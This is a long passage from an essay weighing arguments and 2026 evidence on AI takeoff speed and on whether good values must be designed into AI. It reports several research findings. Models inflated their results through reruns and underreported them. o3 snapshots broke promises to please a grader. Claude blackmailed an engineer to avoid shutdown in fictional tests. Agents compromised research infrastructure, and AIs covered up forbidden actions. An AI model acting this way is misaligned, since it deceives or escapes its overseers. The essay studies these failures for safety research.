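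Christiano estimated that AI risk reduces the expected value of the future by about 10 per cent, and that a concerted effort could halve that loss. He listed several "saving throws", any one of which would avert disaster. The problem might not exist, it might take only a little effort to handle, or people might agree not to build dangerous AI. If each had an independent 50 per cent chance of saving us, all three would fail one time in eight. The risk would be higher if they tended to fail together, as they might if a deceptive AI convinced everyone that there was no problem.

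He also argued that few things can each reduce the future's expected value by 10 per cent or more, because many such losses would leave almost none. A hundred losses of 10 per cent would leave 0.9^100, or about 0.003 per cent, of the original value. Commenters objected that this shows where effort is most worthwhile, not how safe we are. For someone falling from a ninety-storey building, almost all hope of survival depends on there being a net, but they will almost certainly die.

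Gleave thought there was about a 10 per cent chance that safety is as hard as in a caricature of MIRI's view. He expected AI researchers to solve the safety problems eventually, but still saw a case for working on safety, partly because the field was not then focused on building safe and reliable systems.

### How good the values have to be

Joe Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic but speaks for himself on this subject, questions how good an AI's values need to be. In December 2025 he accepted that present methods may well produce AI with strange, alien motives, but denied that disaster follows. In his view, small flaws in an AI's values are fatal if the AI is going to become dictator of the universe and pursue those values as far as they will go, but he would not trust a human in that position either. He thinks developers should aim for the lower standard of AI that follows instructions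 safely and lets people correct it.

Carlsmith compares AI with alien motives to image classifiers. People can alter a photograph of a gorilla so that a classifier labels it a school bus, a mistake no human would make, yet classifiers do decently on most new pictures. Anyone who argues that alien motives will lead to catastrophe has to show that the strangeness will appear in the situations that matter and that it will lead the AI to seize power. Carlsmith knows of no argument that an AI's willingness to accept correction is fragile in the way that its values may be.

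A listener objected that a powerful AI will search for unusual options as well as come across them, and so is more likely to find the cases where its values and ours disagree. Carlsmith answered that an AI could reject any plan that involves lying or resisting shutdown, as an honest person rejects lies. A slightly odd idea of honesty should do less harm if the AI only uses it to rule out plans than if the AI tries to be as honest as possible. He conceded that an AI pursuing some long-term result might still find a bad plan that its rules did not cover.

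Carlsmith also thinks that AI may turn out more human-like than people expect, because developers form its character from human writing. That could make it easier to instil decency. But it could also lead AI to react as a human would to a situation no human has been in. A person whose makers could rewrite their mind or switch them off might well resent it.

Lowering the standard raises both v0 and v1. Suppose, for illustration, that perfect values have a 2 per cent chance without special effort and a 90 per cent chance with it, while values good enough for a correctable AI have chances of 60 and 95 per cent. Lowering the standard then shrinks the design gap from 0.88 to 0.35. Carlsmith does not claim that ordinary training is enough, and he wants much more research into how AI behaves outside the situations it was trained on.

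He also wants developers to test an AI thoroughly at one level of ability before giving it more power. If they copied a human mind into a computer, they would want to get to know it before trusting it with a dangerous job, and they would not give it an intelligence-boosting drug on its first day. A sudden takeoff would be much like the drug, because the AI that gained power would no longer be the one people had tested.

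## Evidence on how fast and how concentrated AI power is becoming

Carlsmith's advice to get to know an AI before giving it more power assumes that people will have time to do so and will still be able to refuse it that power afterwards. The outcome gap also depends on both. Most of the evidence comes from the companies that build AI, and the few outside studies are small. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report from a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that information from the companies depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases.

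### Can AI speed up its own development?

In June, Stan (2026) reported in *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause* that Anthropic's model Claude wrote about 80 per cent of the company's production code. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Anthropic adds that AI is not yet capable of what the industry calls recursive self-improvement, which means designing its own successor without human help.

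The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much it speeds up research. Compilers have written nearly all the world's machine code for decades, while programmers still decided what the programs should do. Suppose coding takes up half the time of a research project and AI makes the coding ten times faster. The project then takes 55 per cent as long as before, so research goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double its speed.

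That limit would disappear if AI took over the other half too. If AI instantly does all but a fraction r of the work, research speeds up by a factor of 1/r, which is 2 when r is 1/2 and 100 when r is 1/100. Several years of modest gains could therefore come before a very steep rise. But experiments would still need chips and time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) acknowledges that the tasks hardest to automate will become the bottlenecks, and that computing power may hold back progress more as other obstacles shrink.

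OpenAI reports that by mid-August its research staff were running AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. This figure measures running time, although Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described it as three days of research output. An agent that spends a day on a dead end adds as much to the figure as one that spends a day making a discovery. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning was a minimal part of what the agents produced.

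Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates how much of the company's research and development is done by AI. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 research and development tasks from its internal records and rated them on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude led about 26 per cent of the work in August, up from below 1 per cent in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from general instructions while people supervised. None of the work was fully autonomous.

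The share of tasks above a line can jump while ability grows steadily, if many tasks were just below the line, so a rise from 1 to 26 per cent in six months doesn't necessarily mean a takeoff has started. A Claude model did the rating, so the figure also needs an outside check.

Epoch AI, a research group, tested whether AI can invent a better way to train AI (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each on specialised chips, with no internet access. Each had to devise a new post-training method that beat a strong existing one. Post-training is the stage that turns a model trained on raw text into a useful product. Epoch compared the results with SDPO, a method invented by humans in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

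On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain. Its method also slowed training, and the figure fell to 15 per cent when Epoch compared scores after similar amounts of time. Sol seems to have got even that by copying earlier methods. In the full report (Owen 2026), Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent of SDPO's gain.

Both models made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will beat the true score by about 1.5 points on average. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. Someone therefore has to check every result, which uses up some of the time that automation saves.

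Epoch also tried newer models whose training data probably included descriptions of SDPO. GPT-6 Astra came closest, rebuilding part of the method without saying so, while Fable 5.1 abandoned it after several bad experiments. Knowing the method helped, but Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out are still bottlenecks.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, set a less tightly defined task. They gave two agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of one unpublished paper each, and asked people who had written the original papers to grade the results. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, time on specialised chips, and full use of a computer and the web. The graders gave one agent's paper 2 out of 6 and the other's 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

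The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing machines and produced complete papers. But they were bad at choosing which ideas to pursue. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas after quick tests on small datasets. An AI reviewer available to the agents rejected every draft over fifteen rounds of revision, and the agents responded mainly by adding caveats. Each finished with more than half its money unspent. Another run with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in nearly all the same ways.

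The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew they were reading AI-written work. Kapoor and Narayanan, who call AI a normal technology, worked on the study. But before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors they could not fix, and this did not happen.

The AI reviews also identified many of the faults that the human graders later found. If AI can recognise good research more reliably than it can produce it, developers could use those judgements to train AI systems to do better research, and improve them quickly. But both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the AI reviewers recognised quality or would have rejected any paper. They also don't know how much progress at leading companies depends on open-ended research. If most progress comes from raising scores on well-defined measures,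 AI could speed it up a great deal without better judgement.

According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller OpenAI model, Luna, from a fairly vague request. More recent results are mixed. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's finding in November that agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks related to running finished models. The same month, Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) described a test in which five models, given twelve hours for their experiments, all fell short of the target on 25 machine learning problems.

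Forecasts of a fast takeoff often start from the length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long the task would take a person. In June the evaluation group METR (2026) tried to measure this for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to R&D World, one way of treating the data gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400 hours, and METR did not consider the figures robust. METR still concluded that Sol did not make fully automated AI research possible.

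In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared such forecasts with companies' own records. At an 80 per cent success rate, the task lengths he derived from benchmarks were 33 times those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times those in Google's. A gap of that size would not by itself rule out a fast takeoff, because AI would close a 33-fold gap in about 20 months if task length doubled every four months. More importantly, Naam found that the lengths in OpenAI's data grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

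Overall, the evidence fits a real speed-up in engineering, while people still limit the pace of the rest of AI research. Nobody has shown that advances in AI speed up further research enough to make each advance come sooner than the last. But the two outside studies mostly tested models that companies have since surpassed, so they are better evidence about the middle of 2026 than about the next few years.

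### Does one project pull away?

In October 2026, no company had a clear public lead. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch's index of general ability, with Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied behind them. The best open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, did about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models from six or seven months earlier.

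A lag of that length would matter far more in a fast takeoff. Suppose a follower matches the leader's progress 6.5 months later. The leader would be about 1.5 times as capable as the follower if ability doubles every year, and about 90 times as capable if it doubles every month. A close race now is therefore weak evidence that the race would stay close during an intelligence explosion.

Hanson's list of what lengthens or shortens a lead helps to explain why the race is close:

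| Factor | In 2026 | Likely effect on a lead |
|---|---|---|
| Information leaks | Open-weight models follow within months, and rivals can train on a leading model's answers, a technique called distillation | Shortens it |
| Secrecy | OpenAI was training Astra in July, while the public had older models | Lengthens it, and hides it |
| Unequal resources | One in ten OpenAI researchers uses over $7,000 of AI a day, more than twice what each academic agent had for a whole paper | Lengthens it over small rivals, but less over other giants |
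| Cumulative advantage | Claude leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work | Lengthens it if rivals' AI is worse at the job |
| Lumpy design | OpenAI describes progress as many steps that all have to go right | Shortens it |
| Shared suppliers | The leading companies rely on a few chipmakers, which gain by selling to several of them | Shortens it |

Cumulative advantage is the hardest of these to judge. When every leading company uses AI of similar quality for research, they all speed up together, as Hanson would expect. But a company that kept a much better model to itself could use it to build the next one while its rivals worked with the models on sale. Public rankings would not show this advantage until the company released a better model. If it held back its best model for three months, a public lead of six months would be an actual lead of nine.

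Secrecy and cumulative advantage therefore matter more in combination. Distillation also does little to help rivals catch up with a hidden model, because they can't collect its answers. The public evidence favours Hanson's view of how easily ability has spread so far, but it doesn't show whether the best internal models are as close in ability as the products are.

Nor does a close race answer those who expect a gradual loss of control, since they never relied on one project winning.

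### Can people still reverse course?

On 12 June 2026 the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most powerful models from the market (Lee, 2026, *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*). The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using one of them, Fable 5. Fable 5 was still unavailable two weeks later (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*), and an October analysis in Lawfare dates the models' return to 1 July, after 19 days. Under pressure from the government, OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to organisations that officials had vetted, according to the risk analysts at RANE (2026).

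The withdrawal is good evidence that a government could still take the most capable AI on the market away from its users, and that a leading company would comply. It is weaker evidence that people could manage without AI, because customers lost only two models for less than three weeks and could turn to others. The imaginary country that handed its food supply and power grid to AI would find it far harder to manage if it had to switch off every system at once.

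The models also came back into service, so Anthropic had evidently kept their weights, the numbers produced by training that a company needs to run a model. The order was addressed to a company, which had to consider courts, customers and its business. The episode did not test an AI that wanted to stay in operation and could copy itself, deceive its operators or threaten them. Yudkowsky and Soares's warning about testing a future dictator in a small town applies here.

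The usefulness of a power to stop AI also depends on the judgement of those who use it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* includes criticism that the withdrawal was arbitrary and suspicion that it had more to do with a feud over military uses of Claude than with safety. By August the government had reportedly completed a framework for such decisions but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

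A less famous episode at OpenAI is more informative because the AI itself caused the trouble. On 20 July the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its latest models for two weeks. On 7 August it restricted Astra further because of early evidence that the model might have critical cyberattack abilities.

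So people could still stop the work, but most of the freed computing power went to other models. In the week after the August restrictions, the computing power that OpenAI gave to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent in the workloads it analysed. The amount for other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which made up about 85 per cent of the loss. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2 per cent. Restricting one dangerous model is much easier than slowing AI development as a whole. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has asked companies to slow down voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules.

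People also depend on AI to find out when they should intervene. IT之家 gives Anthropic's figures for August, when its agents made more than a billion decisions and an automatic system blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 records of completed work each week and passes about 50 of the most serious, or one in 2,000, to human reviewers. This may work well, but if the AI doing the sorting missed important cases, by mistake or on purpose, people would probably never see them.

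Open-weight models are even harder to withdraw, because a government can order a company to stop selling a model but can't recall every downloaded copy. If open models stay six or seven months behind in cybersecurity, governments have roughly that long to respond to a dangerous new ability in that field before anyone with the right hardware can use it.

### What the rival views predicted

Several companies now sell AI that can do hours of skilled research work, and none has taken over. This counts against Yudkowsky's 2013 picture of the years before a sudden takeoff, and in favour of Hanson's expectation that many firms would share the growth. It counts less against the sudden takeoff itself, since Yudkowsky also allowed that an AI might take years to reach the critical point.

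Suppose, for illustration, that someone gave even odds to a local jump and to shared growth, and thought a close race in 2026 had a 40 per cent chance if a jump was coming and an 80 per cent chance if it was not. Seeing the close race should lower their probability of a jump from a half to a third, which is a real change but still leaves a large risk.

The growing share of research that a company's own AI can lead is a more serious challenge to Hanson's view. If Claude's share kept rising until Anthropic needed little new knowledge from anyone else, Hanson's comparison with Engelbart's team would be much weaker. Narayanan and Kapoor would still expect slow adoption to limit AI's influence, even if research went very fast.

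Measuring how fast AI improves with a fixed supply of chips would help decide between these views. If AI led nearly all of a company's research and each further gain of the same size still took as long as the last, a sudden takeoff would look much less likely. If the gains came faster and faster while rivals and open models fell further behind, Hanson's case would look much weaker. The comparison would have to include unreleased models, so it would need inspectors with access to them.

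Those who expect a gradual loss of control predict that each pause in using AI will be more disruptive than the one before, and that people will check a shrinking share of what AI does. Neither speed nor rankings would reveal these changes. A useful test would be to switch off AI in one hospital, tax office or power company for a week every year and record how much of the work the staff could still do.

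## Evidence on whether good values have to be designed in

The design gap is harder to observe than a race between companies because the leading companies train every model they sell to behave well. A sold model's behavior therefore reflects both what it would have done anyway and what its makers added. To learn about v0, the chance of good values without deliberate design, researchers have to run experiments, often on models the public never uses.

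### What undesigned values would look like

It isn't obvious which model such an experiment should use. A model fresh from pretraining, the stage in which it learns to continue text, has no settled character and can continue a nurse's diary as readily as a villain's speech. Later training determines which character users meet. In that training, a company could reward only ability, such as correct code and solved problems, or it could add the safety work that its customers expect. Rohin Shah was counting on that ordinary safety work when he was optimistic about AI developed without a special movement. An experiment that leaves out the safety work is better evidence about ability training alone than about the products companies will sell.

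Good behaviour can also have the wrong cause. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a program that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but had learned to recognise which hospital took the picture. It would stop giving correct answers if the sicker patients went to a different hospital.

A test result such as "1 per cent misbehaviour" also measures something different from v0 and v1. It is the share of test situations in which one model behaves badly, whereas v0 and v1 are chances that an AI's values are good. A model that misbehaves in 1 per cent of tests may have decent goals that it applies unreliably, or bad goals that rarely affect what it does in tests.

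### What a model learns from its grader

Companies improve their models with reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores each attempt. A model can score well by doing what its developers want, or by working out what the grader rewards and doing that. The two tendencies look identical as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues call the second tendency reward-seeking and distinguished it from the first by changing what a model believed about its grader.

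They made two copies of a model and trained each on about 9,000 invented documents, including memos, news articles and training manuals. In the first copy's documents, the grader preferred single quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones. In the second copy's documents, the preferences were the other way round. Either kind of quotation mark works equally well in the programming language they used, so the choice showed whom the model was trying to please. They measured:

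gap = (how often the model does X when the grader wants X and the developers want the opposite) − (how often it does X when those wishes are reversed)

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preferences over the users'. The documents had to describe the two sets of preferences as conflicting, because a model that learned only about the grader's might reasonably infer that everyone else shared them. Højmark and colleagues also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, since a capable model may recognise that as a test. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and chose the users' style.

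The first trials of the method used models deliberately trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. The method usually identified which of these a model had been trained to please, although the user-pleasing model seemed to lean slightly towards the grader in three of four tests.

They then applied it to four snapshots of OpenAI's model o3, from a training run that aimed at ability and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the snapshots' tendency to side with the grader grew during training. The rise was clear in two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two. When the documents instead set users, leadership and an invented EU law against one another, the gaps changed comparatively little.

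A further experiment tested honesty instead of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. The table gives the share of attempts in which it broke the promise.

| Snapshot of o3 | Documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents in which the grader rewards honesty |
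|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, produced a similar pattern. Someone who saw only the right-hand column would think the late snapshot was more honest than the early one.

The late snapshot was already breaking the promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task made little difference. After reading either set of documents, the early snapshot broke the promise much less often than before. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much text about honesty made the models more honest in general.

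The results apply only to the kinds of task tested. They don't show whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, and some unnoticed feature of the documents may have favoured the grader. During a training course, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the study with Olmo 3, an open model whose makers published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). The effect did not appear. That doesn't refute the finding about o3, but it is a reason not to assume that all such training produces reward-seeking.

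The size of the effect also varied between models that had learned to cheat on tests. One such version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, had an average gap of 86 points in favour of the grader, compared with 33 for the original. For the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, the gap was only 15 points in the version that had learned to cheat and 2 in the original.

Weaker signs appear in models that companies later released. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in around 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

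A reward-seeking model isn't necessarily hostile, and the late snapshot usually kept its promise when it expected honesty to be rewarded. But an AI with decisive power might no longer have a grader, or might take control of the grading.

### Why varied training may favour general strategies

Reinforcement learning changes how common different traits are in a model's behaviour. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures behind these changes. It predicts that more varied training, with the same total computing power, favours strategies that work across many kinds of task, such as reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* explores the same idea with a toy model and finds that enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare.

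A simplified example, which comes from neither work, shows why. Suppose training includes 30 rewards, split equally among the types of task. Each strategy has a weight that doubles whenever it would earn a reward. Reward-seeking earns rewards in every type of task and a narrow habit in only one, but reward-seeking starts with a millionth of a habit's weight.

- With two types of task, each habit doubles 15 times and reward-seeking doubles 30 times, which still leaves it about 30 times weaker.
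- With three types, each habit doubles 10 times and reward-seeking draws level.
- With ten types, each habit doubles only 3 times and reward-seeking ends up more than 100 times stronger.

However, doing what the developers meant is also a general strategy, so in the example it would gain as much from varied training as reward-seeking does. The two strategies earn different rewards only where the grader makes mistakes. If a grader wrongly scores 1 per cent of 10,000 tasks, training favours reward-seeking about 100 times and almost never favours doing what the developers meant. Varied training would therefore be less worrying if graders were more accurate.

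Apollo Research tested its framework on several models and training set-ups. Knowing which way the pressures push is far from enough to predict a future AI's values, which also depend on how common each trait was at the start and how long training lasts.

### How one bad lesson can spread

Ordinary training data can also contain bad examples that nobody chose for their moral content. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained the language model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied insecure computer code without warning the user. The trained model then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, including the opinion that AI should enslave humans. The original model never gave such answers to the researchers' selected questions, while the trained model did about 20 per cent of the time. Because the questions were selected, this figure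 doesn't estimate how often the model would behave this way in everyday use.

In a control experiment, the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. Training on nearly the same code then did not have this effect. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly hand over bad code. Later work, including work by Wang and colleagues, supports this explanation. Pretraining leaves a model able to play many characters, and training on one kind of misconduct strengthens a harmful character that also behaves badly in other situations.

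Developers can sometimes limit the damage through inoculation prompting, in which they tell the model during training that a shortcut is acceptable, so that taking it no longer implies a dishonest character. Højmark and colleagues describe this as a partial remedy.

The insecure-code result lowers confidence in v0, because a company could damage a model's character by accident. But if training on narrow misconduct can worsen a model's wider behavior, training on narrow good conduct might improve it, which would make good values easier to design in.

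### What deliberate training adds

In 2025 Anthropic reported that AI models from several companies sometimes did terrible things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated the causes of this behavior in Anthropic's own models.

They concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of that training had consisted of chats in which Claude had no tools, but in the dilemmas it acted on its own. It apparently fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AI characters, probably in part from science fiction. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the test gave the AI a name other than Claude. If this explanation is right, the blackmail was an unplanned example of what a model does where nobody has designed its behaviour.

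Kutasov and colleagues then compared ways to fill this gap. The table gives Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour in three tests, which involved blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
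| Similar examples with better moral reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples with moral reasoning | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The advice examples were much less like the test than the other examples were, because a person faced the dilemma and the AI only talked about it. Training on them still worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about AI resisting temptation. It also led to better results on a broader automated audit, where direct training on similar dilemmas had brought no improvement.

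The quality of the advice mattered. Claude's constitution, which Askell and Carlsmith wrote with colleagues, describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, which includes being honest and not undermining appropriate human oversight. When preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this step, misbehaviour rose from about 1 per cent to 19 per cent.

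In one experiment, documents about the constitution, combined with stories about admirable AI, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment on smaller models, the benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Training a model directly on dilemmas like those in a test can make it look safer than it is. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, and the model then hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had received the newer kinds of training.

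Even after training on the constitution with the newer methods, models gave different answers to "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?", which suggests that they had not fully taken on the character. Kutasov and colleagues worked mostly with small and medium-sized models, and they do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks reward cheating.

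Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is more pessimistic. He works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is an expert's overall judgement, and he gives no success rate, but it is compatible with the experiments in *Teaching Claude Why*, where the obvious method worked narrowly and better ones took many attempts to find. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so the problem is not confined to fictional tests.

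Evidence from outside Anthropic is also mixed. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to strengthen traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction, and found improvements on several other tests of alignment. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results with a small open model from OpenAI but got much weaker results with other models. They suspect their training data was not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve. OpenAI presents the traits as a starting point for experiments and says a wider public discussion is needed to decide which values AI should have.

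AI may also make some of the design work easier. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on tests that the agents had not trained against and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But all ten faults already had public tests, so the agents could measure their progress. Reward-seeking is harder to reduce, because a reward-seeking model can pass such tests.

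### How optimists and pessimists read the results

An optimist can point out that the o3 snapshots lacked the safety training that commercial models receive. The blackmail problem appeared in a fictional test before it could do much harm, and the company found a likely cause. Training on a few million tokens of good advice (about as much text as 25 novels) nearly removed the problem. Shah had predicted roughly this course of events. Good conduct also spread from giving advice to using tools, which suggests that developers needn't foresee every situation.

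An optimist can add that current models are often decent. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay first written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) judges most current language models to be "pretty well aligned". evhub would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection over what an average human would want after the same reflection, but is very worried about future models.

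A pessimist would say that safety training is working against pressure from reinforcement learning, which made o3 more sensitive to its grader and which companies are doing much more of. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* observes that current AIs routinely write the expected answers into their code, train on test questions and play down problems in order to score well. It argues that this behaviour increasingly resembles a family of motives centred on doing well in training and evaluations. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, however, says it is far from certain that AIs will develop such motives.

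The two sides disagree most about what the advice training changed. It may have made Claude care more about acting well, or it may have taught Claude that its graders reward ethical behaviour. In a test, a model that cares about good conduct and one that only understands it would both refuse to blackmail the engineer. The breadth of the improvement slightly favours the first explanation, because a lesson about what graders like in a chat need not apply when an AI is acting alone. But a model would also behave well if it had learned a general lesson about graders and recognised the dilemma as a test.

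The dispute is also partly about what counts as design. Suppose an optimist gives a model trained only for ability a 0.2 chance of good values, a model with ordinary commercial safety work a 0.8 chance, and a model from a special research programme a 0.9 chance. Design would then raise the chance by up to 0.7, but the special programme would supply only 0.1 of that. A pessimist's figures might be 0.02, 0.05 and 0.3, which would make ordinary safety work nearly useless and the special programme much more important. The experiments support the view, which both people hold, that some design is needed. They help much less in choosing between 0.8 and 0.05 for ordinary safety work, because companies have so far applied it only to AI that people can still correct.

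### From weak systems to powerful ones

Tests that use fictional dilemmas have the same weakness as Yudkowsky and Soares's small-town test of a future dictator, because a model that recognises the fiction may behave well only because it is being tested. Even if it doesn't recognise the fiction, blackmailing one engineer is a much smaller temptation than permanent control of the world's resources.

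Small uncertainties about an AI's behaviour also become real risks when it makes many decisions. If a model resists temptation in all of 1,000 independent tests, a standard statistical rule gives 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate in such situations is below about 0.3 per cent. Anthropic's agents made about a billion decisions in August. If one in a million had offered a similar temptation, a failure rate of 0.3 per cent would have meant three failures among 1,000 temptations. People could correct three failures today, but one might be too many if the AI were beyond correction. The 0.3 per cent limit may not apply to such an AI, because its situation would differ from the tests.

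More capable models are also becoming harder to inspect. Researchers often judge a model's motives by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. His team is putting more effort into reading models' internal activity directly.

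Tests on weak systems provide some evidence about stronger ones. Kutasov and colleagues saw improvements in every Claude model they released with the new methods, beginning with Opus 4.5, and the methods that Chen's agents found still worked on larger models. If modest gains in ability made alignment training stop working, these studies would probably have shown it. But a larger model still has supervisors who can retrain it, and no longer needing their approval changes its position far more than becoming larger does.

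Bad results from current models are stronger evidence about more powerful AI than good results are. The late o3 snapshot's broken promises are direct evidence that training for ability can produce a model that puts its grader's approval above keeping its word, and greater power would be no reason to expect it to behave better. A promise the same model kept while it believed the grader rewarded honesty is much weaker evidence that it would keep one when nobody could reward or punish it.

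## How the likelihood of such events changes the value of friendly AI research

Nobody can yet test how an AI would behave once people could no longer correct it, but funders and researchers still have to decide how much friendly AI research is worth. The need for friendliness, which multiplies the design gap by the outcome gap, assumes that the event happens. The value of a piece of research also depends on how likely the event is:

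**gain from research = p × (g1 − g0) × Δv**

Here p is the probability of the event, g1 − g0 is the outcome gap, and Δv is how much the research raises the chance that the AI's values are good. For any one project, Δv is far smaller than the design gap, which compares deliberate design with none at all, because a single project adds only a little to work that other people will do anyway.

If several kinds of event are possible and they don't overlap, their gains add up. All the numbers in this example are invented:

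| Kind of event | p | Outcome gap | Δv | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.0005 | 0.0000225 |
| Gradual transition | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.001 | 0.00016 |
| Both | | | | 0.0001825 |

The research raises the chance of a good outcome by about 1 in 5,500, and the gradual transition contributes about seven times as much to that increase as the sudden takeover. Ruling out a sudden takeover would lower the increase by only 12 per cent, so doubting that one will happen does not by itself defeat the case for the research. The two would contribute equally only if the chance of a sudden takeover were about 36 per cent.

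In the example, the gradual transition has a larger Δv because people would have longer to put the research into practice, and a smaller outcome gap because institutions would matter as well as values. If weak institutions shrank that gap to 0.1, the gradual transition would still contribute nearly twice as much as the sudden takeover.

Friendly AI research can have a positive gain without being the best use of money. In 2013, writing for MIRI, Muehlhauser set out an argument that it might be the best use. The argument was that the future could last for billions of years, that its course depends more on machine superintelligence than on anything else, and that friendly AI research may be the best way to influence that. He considered the last step the most dubious, and listed strategy research and better forecasting among the alternatives. Work on institutions is another. If the AI's values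 in the gradual transition have an even chance of being bad, work that raised g0 by 0.001 would add 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0002, slightly more than the 0.00016 from friendly AI research.

### Splitting the probability into steps

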